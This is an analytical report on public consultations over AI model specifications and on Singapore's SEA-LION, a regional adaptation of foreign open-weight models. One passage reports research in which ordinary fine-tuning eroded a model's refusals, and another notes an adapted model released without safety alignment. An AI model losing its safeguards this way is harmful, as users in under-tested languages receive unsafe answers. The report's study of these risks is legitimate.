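This opportunity is limited to a few models. As of November 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published detailed specifications of how their models should behave, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). People who wanted to influence how Llama or Qwen should behave therefore had no detailed specification to comment on.

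| Consultation | People | Countries and languages | Change in a model traced to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | United States, in English | One principle in Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries, with questions in English | Clearer wording on political content in the Model Spec |
| Anthropic Interviewer, December 2025 | 80,508 | 159 countries, 70 languages | None reported |
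| Anthropic Public Record, late 2025 | 51,993 | United States | None reported |
| Global Dialogues, seven waves | About 7,500 | 55 to 65 countries per wave, several languages | None reported |

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited people in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Chile and South Africa. About a third of them lived in the United States. Each person read between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their reasons in their own language.

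OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80 percent of the time. This figure may be inflated, because the model had learned from human preferences in training and may have relied on them as well as on the Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

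OpenAI's staff and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its models may write political content for a broad audience. OpenAI rejected a popular request for political content tailored to particular people and postponed another for erotica for adults. It did not check with the participants that its proposals matched what they had meant.

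If the participants outside the United States were spread evenly, each country had about 37. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the survey could not have shown what Kenyans want or whether they differ from Chileans.

In January 2026 OpenAI published the survey's raw material, a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good answers that participants had written or rated. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) compared these criteria with the preferences of people from 31 countries who had not taken part. When the criteria favoured one of two answers, these people preferred the same answer a little over 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

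One request in the dataset asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary. When Hitzig and colleagues condensed the criteria to four that did not conflict, they left out the one about Islam. They acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects participants' dominant views. An English-reading requirement would exclude most people in rural Senegal, who might have weighed that criterion differently.

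The clearest case of a company training a model on public input is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the popular rules into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes. In this method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the constitution, and an AI judge then rewards the answers that follow it best.

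The experimental model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and performed equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of Claude 3, which is sold around the world. This is the best-documented change to come from a consultation, and the group consulted included nobody outside the United States.

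Anthropic's later consultations have been much larger but have covered different questions. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, conducted by Claude, about their hopes and worries concerning AI. Anthropic reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. People who don't use Claude, including nearly everyone in the countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, could not take part.

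The Public Record surveyed the general population, including non-users, but only in the United States. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June, the day of the export-control order, and said it planned to expand the survey abroad. The questions covered jobs, regulation and trust, and the answers would be hard to turn into an instruction for Claude. In July, Anthropic promised in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) to report publicly on what it does about people's concerns.

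**The Global Dialogues.** The Collective Intelligence Project also runs its own surveys, which are unrelated to the UN meeting despite the name. Each wave asks about 1,000 people around the world for their views on AI. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked how closely the participants resemble the world's population, using the formula

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population).

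Suppose three countries have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the population but supply 70, 20 and 10 percent of the sample. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the index is 0.80. One respondent in five would have to come from a different country for the sample to match the population exactly.

The Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for how well participants represented the world by gender and 0.83 by continent, but only 0.60 by country. When Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together, the score fell to 0.34, although a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could have reached 0.79. They also found that some much larger and more expensive surveys scored below 0.22 because they covered too few countries. The Global Dialogues are therefore a fair guide to broad differences between continents, but a poor guide to the views of specific groups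 such as young women in Ghana. No lab appears to have said that the Dialogues led it to change a model.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics argue that these consultations make a company's decisions look democratic while leaving the company free to ignore the answers. OpenAI's own account partly supports this criticism. OpenAI describes greater legitimacy as a key goal of the research, and accepts that a largely automated process may not provide enough of it. It also says that public input is less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in its Spec. OpenAI chose the questions, the participants and which answers to act on, and a Kenyan who disagreed with the outcome had no way to appeal.

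The best argument for consultation is that it influences how models are trained. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a "shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance", and no regulator outside the United States and China has written any part of such a document for a frontier lab. A block like Indonesia's can force a company to withdraw a feature, and the EU can fine one, but neither decides how a model weighs frankness against tact in an answer about abortion. Even in Estonia, where OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the national curriculum, it trains its models to follow the same Spec as everywhere else.

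Consultation is one of several channels of influence. British government testers prompted OpenAI to train its classifiers further, and anyone with the skills and computing power can retrain an open-weight model. But those routes require an institute or a budget, while people can answer a survey without either. This is an advantage for small countries, even if very few of their citizens have been surveyed so far.

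A lab's power to overrule a survey can also help people abroad. Participants who supported tailored political messages were judging single answers, and could not easily picture a campaign that sends a different message to each of ten million voters. OpenAI's refusal probably protects elections in Kenya better than the majority's preference would have. The stronger complaint is that the surveys leave out most of the decisions that have affected other countries, such as which languages to include in safety tests, who should get early access to a hacking model, and how much notice users should get before a model is withdrawn.

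A survey on those questions would be affordable. For the Public Record, Anthropic questioned enough Americans to make up samples of 400 people in each of 129 countries, which would give a margin of error of about five points per country. So that the answers could influence its decisions, the lab could promise in advance to publish every proposal that won a majority in most countries, and to either adopt it by a fixed date or explain why not. Participants could vote on the final wording, which OpenAI's participants could not do. It would help if a university or a UN agency chose the questions, since only 15 percent of Americans in the Public Record trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent trusted independent experts.

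## Singapore's SEA-LION: adapting open-weight models to local needs

A government that downloads an open-weight model can change the model's behaviour itself by training it further, whereas people who answer a lab's survey rely on the lab to act on their answers. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has done this for several generations of SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, put the budget for SEA-LION and a second national model at S$70 million (about US$54 million) and said that SEA-LION was not a frontier model competing in global rankings.

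### How retraining works

AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models, which were small, from scratch in 2023. It has since built on other developers' models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for version 3, which has one form built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and another on Google's Gemma 2. Version 3 supports English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Malay, Thai, Burmese, Lao, Filipino, Tamil and Khmer.

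AI Singapore began by training each model on another 200 billion tokens of text, using the same next-token prediction as in its original training. After small trials, it chose a mix of 55 percent regional languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent computer code. It included the English and code because a model trained only on new material loses some of what it had learned. At this stage, a country decides which languages the model learns and whose accounts of the country's history and laws are in the training text.

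AI Singapore then trained SEA-LION on instruction data, which pairs example requests with good answers. These pairs teach a model what a helpful answer looks like, which requests to decline and how to decline them. A country could use them to teach refusals that sound polite in Thai, or to cover offences under its own law. AI Singapore used 16.8 million pairs. The first 9.5 million were mostly English examples of reasoning, mathematics and code. Two foreign models, Google's Gemma 2 from the United States and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from China, generated about five million of the rest in Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers wrote some examples by hand, but the two models wrote most of the answers that taught SEA-LION how to respond in the region's languages.

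In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. AI Singapore used a method called SimPO, which trains the model to give the better answer a higher average probability per token than the worse one, by a set margin. Whoever marks the answers decides questions of judgement, such as how frankly the model should discuss religion. Preference training can also make a model worse at some tasks. In the Llama version, the score for conversation in Indonesian rose from 56 to 68 out of 100, but the score for Tamil language tasks fell from 35 to 26.

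AI Singapore recovered much of the loss by merging, which combines the parameters of related models, roughly like taking a weighted average. The last merge included the original Llama, which probably also moved the model back towards Meta's choices about what to refuse. The finished Llama version averaged 61.8 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test of Southeast Asian languages, up from 41.5 for the original. The Gemma version rose from 55.3 to 69.4.

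A country can also decide which harms to test for and block. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a separate classifier that AI Singapore built for this. Classifiers trained on machine-translated examples do badly on subjects such as local food, traditions and history, so AI Singapore trained SEA-Guard on culturally specific examples in eight languages, including English. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore said in GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that some values in the region may differ from those in the technology giants' models. A classifier is probably the easiest place to account for local differences, because the model itself doesn't have to change. An Indonesian school and a Malaysian bank could use different classifiers with the same SEA-LION model.

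### Learning from a larger model

In 2026, AI Singapore replaced much of this process with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the method used for the September release, which was built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The smaller model first trained on some extra text, then wrote its own answers to requests. A Nemotron model with 550 billion parameters scored these answers, showing at each token what it would have chosen instead, and the training moved the smaller model towards those choices.

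This adaptation takes little computing power. The published chip counts and running times for the larger version, which has 120 billion parameters, come to roughly 8,700 chip-hours. The 4,096-chip cluster on which India's Sarvam trained its models could do that work in about two hours. Salaries, data and failed attempts cost extra, but computing power is clearly not the main obstacle for a country that wants to adapt a model.

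The drawback is that although Singapore chooses the questions, much of the judgement about the answers comes from Nvidia's model. If the large Nemotron tends to refuse a certain kind of request, the smaller model will tend to refuse it too. As good regional models have become easier to make, more of their behaviour seems to come from the foreign developer.

### From Llama to Qwen, and on to Nemotron

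TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (November 2025) reported that AI Singapore had moved SEA-LION from Meta's models to Alibaba's. The new version started from Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud said the model was then trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, about 0.3 percent of the original amount.

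AI Singapore was already using Google's Gemma alongside Llama, so "switch" overstates what happened. It built versions on Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 in May 2026, according to Montalan (2026), a member of the team, and on Nemotron in September. GovInsider also mentions a version built on Apertus, a Swiss model. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a directory entry, lists a fifth generation from November with versions on Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma. AI Singapore now seems to keep several suppliers, so it would still have a base model if one stopped publishing.

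### Results on language and safety

The table gives SEA-HELM scores for the 120-billion-parameter model before and after AI Singapore's work. A score of zero means the model did no better than guessing. The safety scores measure whether a model can recognise harmful or culturally inappropriate material, but not whether it would refuse to produce it.

| Language | Overall, original Nemotron | Overall, SEA-LION | Safety, original Nemotron | Safety, SEA-LION |
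|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

Overall scores rose in every language, most of all in Tamil and Burmese, where the original model was weakest. Safety scores rose on average, mostly because of Tamil. They rose less in Malay and Burmese, and fell in Indonesian and Filipino. The smaller, 30-billion-parameter version still scored zero on safety in Burmese and Tamil, and in Indonesian and Malay it did worse than both Nvidia models that AI Singapore compared it with.

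AI Singapore develops both SEA-LION and the benchmark used to test it, but it does publish scores that are unfavorable to the model. Native speakers help build the benchmark, which makes it more useful than a translated American one.

### Who uses it

In Thailand, SEA-LION has helped migrant workers from different countries with legal disputes, according to GovInsider. More than 200 teams from around the region registered for a 2025 competition to build applications with models such as SEA-LION. The Indonesian technology company GoTo built its Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* reports that the 38 million monthly users of GoPay, GoTo's payment app, have access to an AI assistant called Dira. Many of them may never open it. GoTo has since released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages, which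 businesses may use commercially, according to Yeo (2026) in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*.

As of August 2026, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on Hugging Face showed only about 7,600 direct downloads across all versions, about 63 percent of them for versions built on Qwen. The platform's counts normally cover the past month. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use SEA-LION, since one download can serve a whole ministry and one developer can download the same file many times. But there is no evidence that more than a small share of Southeast Asia's more than 680 million people have knowingly used it.

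### What the base model passes on

Some inherited weaknesses come from Nvidia's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Nemotron needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION system did, which makes answers in these languages slower and more expensive. *SEA-LION-v4.8* also warns that extra training text may bring diminishing returns. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant altering other parts of the model. It created another gap itself by including no Filipino in the extra text.

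Political slant is harder to measure. China's 2023 rules require public generative-AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the US testing body CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but anyone can download the models and check its findings.

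A model's political slant matters in Southeast Asia because Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. None of the eight categories in SEA-HELM measures political slant. AI Singapore could measure it better than almost anyone, since it has retrained Chinese and American models on similar material. It could ask the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron versions the same questions about the disputed islands in Vietnamese, Filipino and Malay. Different answers would mean that retraining had not removed the original model's slant.

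A developer can remove such a slant deliberately. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity used some 40,000 prompts to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. Training on extra Thai and Tamil text would probably not remove the slant as a side effect.

Refusals, however, can weaken by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, further trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3 percent to about 16 percent. Newer models may hold up better, but Ng and colleagues found that training on the extra text weakened another trained behaviour, Llama 3.1's ability to follow instructions.

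AI Singapore's model documentation, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety training. It adds that nobody tested the model against adversarial prompts. This disclosure is honest, but it leaves the hardest work to a clinic or start-up that may have no one who can do it. The model probably still refuses some of the requests that Qwen refuses, but a user can't know which ones without testing.

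### The Indian alternative

India's Sarvam went in the opposite direction from Singapore. It built Sarvam-M on a model from the French company Mistral, and adjusted the training examples to reduce bias and suit Indian users. It then trained two models from scratch for roughly $30 million, which gave it control over all their training text and how they split Indian scripts into tokens.

Training from scratch makes more sense for India, where the government subsidises chips and the domestic market is very large. Singapore, with about six million people, would pay a lot for a weaker model. Even a model trained from scratch will pick up some of a foreign model's behaviour if its developer uses that model to write the instruction data. For most countries, careful work on instruction data and safety tests probably gives more control per dollar than a new base model.

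### How much the world uses Chinese models

OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from under two percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. In June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

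The 61 percent is a share of the tokens processed by the most-used models. If those models carried half of OpenRouter's traffic, it would be about 30 percent of the total. Because the figure counts tokens rather than people, one coding agent running all night can count for more than thousands of students. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, which favours cheap models, and it misses almost everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. It also misses anyone who runs Qwen on their own server, which would make the Chinese share too low. The rise from two percent is too large to be an artefact, but the data can't show what share of the world's AI use goes to Chinese models, or which models a ministry in Jakarta runs.

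### Releases still depend on Washington and Beijing

The American framework agreed in August does not cover open-weight models, and Axios reported that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Gemma and Nemotron therefore remain available to Singapore for now. But in 2025, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the administration weighed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which requires licences for dealings with listed companies.

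Such an order could affect Southeast Asia, because AI Singapore distributes SEA-LION through Hugging Face, an American company, and trained version 3 on Amazon's cloud. A hospital that already had the Qwen version on its own machines could keep running it, but might have trouble getting the next version.

There is less evidence that China will restrict releases. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both the United States and China as tightening control over frontier models. Beijing can also steer its labs informally, as it did when it discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. But in August, Alibaba announced plans to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which it said performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 (The Business Times, *Alibaba releases AI model with performance rivalling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). This was a step towards openness, because Alibaba had kept some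 earlier Max models closed.

If China stopped publishing open-weight models, Singapore would keep the ones it had already downloaded but get no new ones. Singapore would feel the loss within a year or so, because AI Singapore moved from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.6 in six months. There are American alternatives besides Nvidia and Google. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that Reflection's new model, Beam, reasons about as well as the best open model from China's Z.ai. Small countries are better off when two rival powers both publish models, and would be in serious trouble if both stopped.

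### Control for the user, and for anyone else

The main advantage is that no outsider can switch off a downloaded model. The June order against Fable 5 would not have affected a copy of SEA-LION running on a server in Bangkok. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM* claims that the 2025 version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a clinic could use it without sending patients' records to an outside server.

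Criminals are also free to adapt open-weight models. Anthropic can close an attacker's account, but Alibaba can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy of Qwen, or take it back if the model proves dangerous. If Qwen3.8-Max matches Fable in hacking as well as on general tests, then people outside China and the United States face the danger that Anthropic tried to contain, without the protection of its filters.

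SEA-LION adds very little to that danger. AI Singapore starts from models that are already public, and improving a model's Burmese doesn't make it better at breaking into banks. An attacker would choose the strongest original model. Adapted models are more likely to harm their own users, by giving bad medical advice or helping with self-harm in a language where their refusals no longer work. AI Singapore can't recall a faulty version. It could publish a corrected one, but every hospital or company with the old copy would have to install it.

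The safety case against open weights is therefore strongest for frontier models, and weak for a regional model some months behind them. Singapore could reduce the remaining risk with little extra work by releasing each version only after it passes a refusal test in every language it supports, and by including SEA-Guard with the download.

### Whether the threat to switch has changed any lab

Suppliers compete to have Singapore build on their models. Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version, Google has promoted SEA-LION as a success for Gemma, and Nvidia shares the credit for version 4.8. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia has also released a free dataset for Singapore that works with Nemotron and SEA-LION. Nvidia offered this support after SEA-LION moved to Qwen, but there is no evidence that the move prompted it, and Nvidia sells more chips whichever model Singapore uses.

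The clearest change in tone came in June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US order and advertised it as a model without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider this no coincidence. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order can explain the slogan and perhaps the release date, but not the decision to build the model.

None of this changes what a lab trains its models to refuse or how it tests them. Anthropic's published safety tests in September covered no language native to Southeast Asia. Anthropic loosened its filters this year, partly because customers were trying other models, but those customers were mainly businesses that paid it directly. AI Singapore pays nothing for Gemma or Qwen, so if it stopped using them, Google or Alibaba would lose some prestige but very little money.

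The next Nemotron will be a good test of Singapore's influence. In a paper about a joint model, AI Singapore told Nvidia that Nemotron splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into far too many tokens, and only Nvidia can fix that before training begins.
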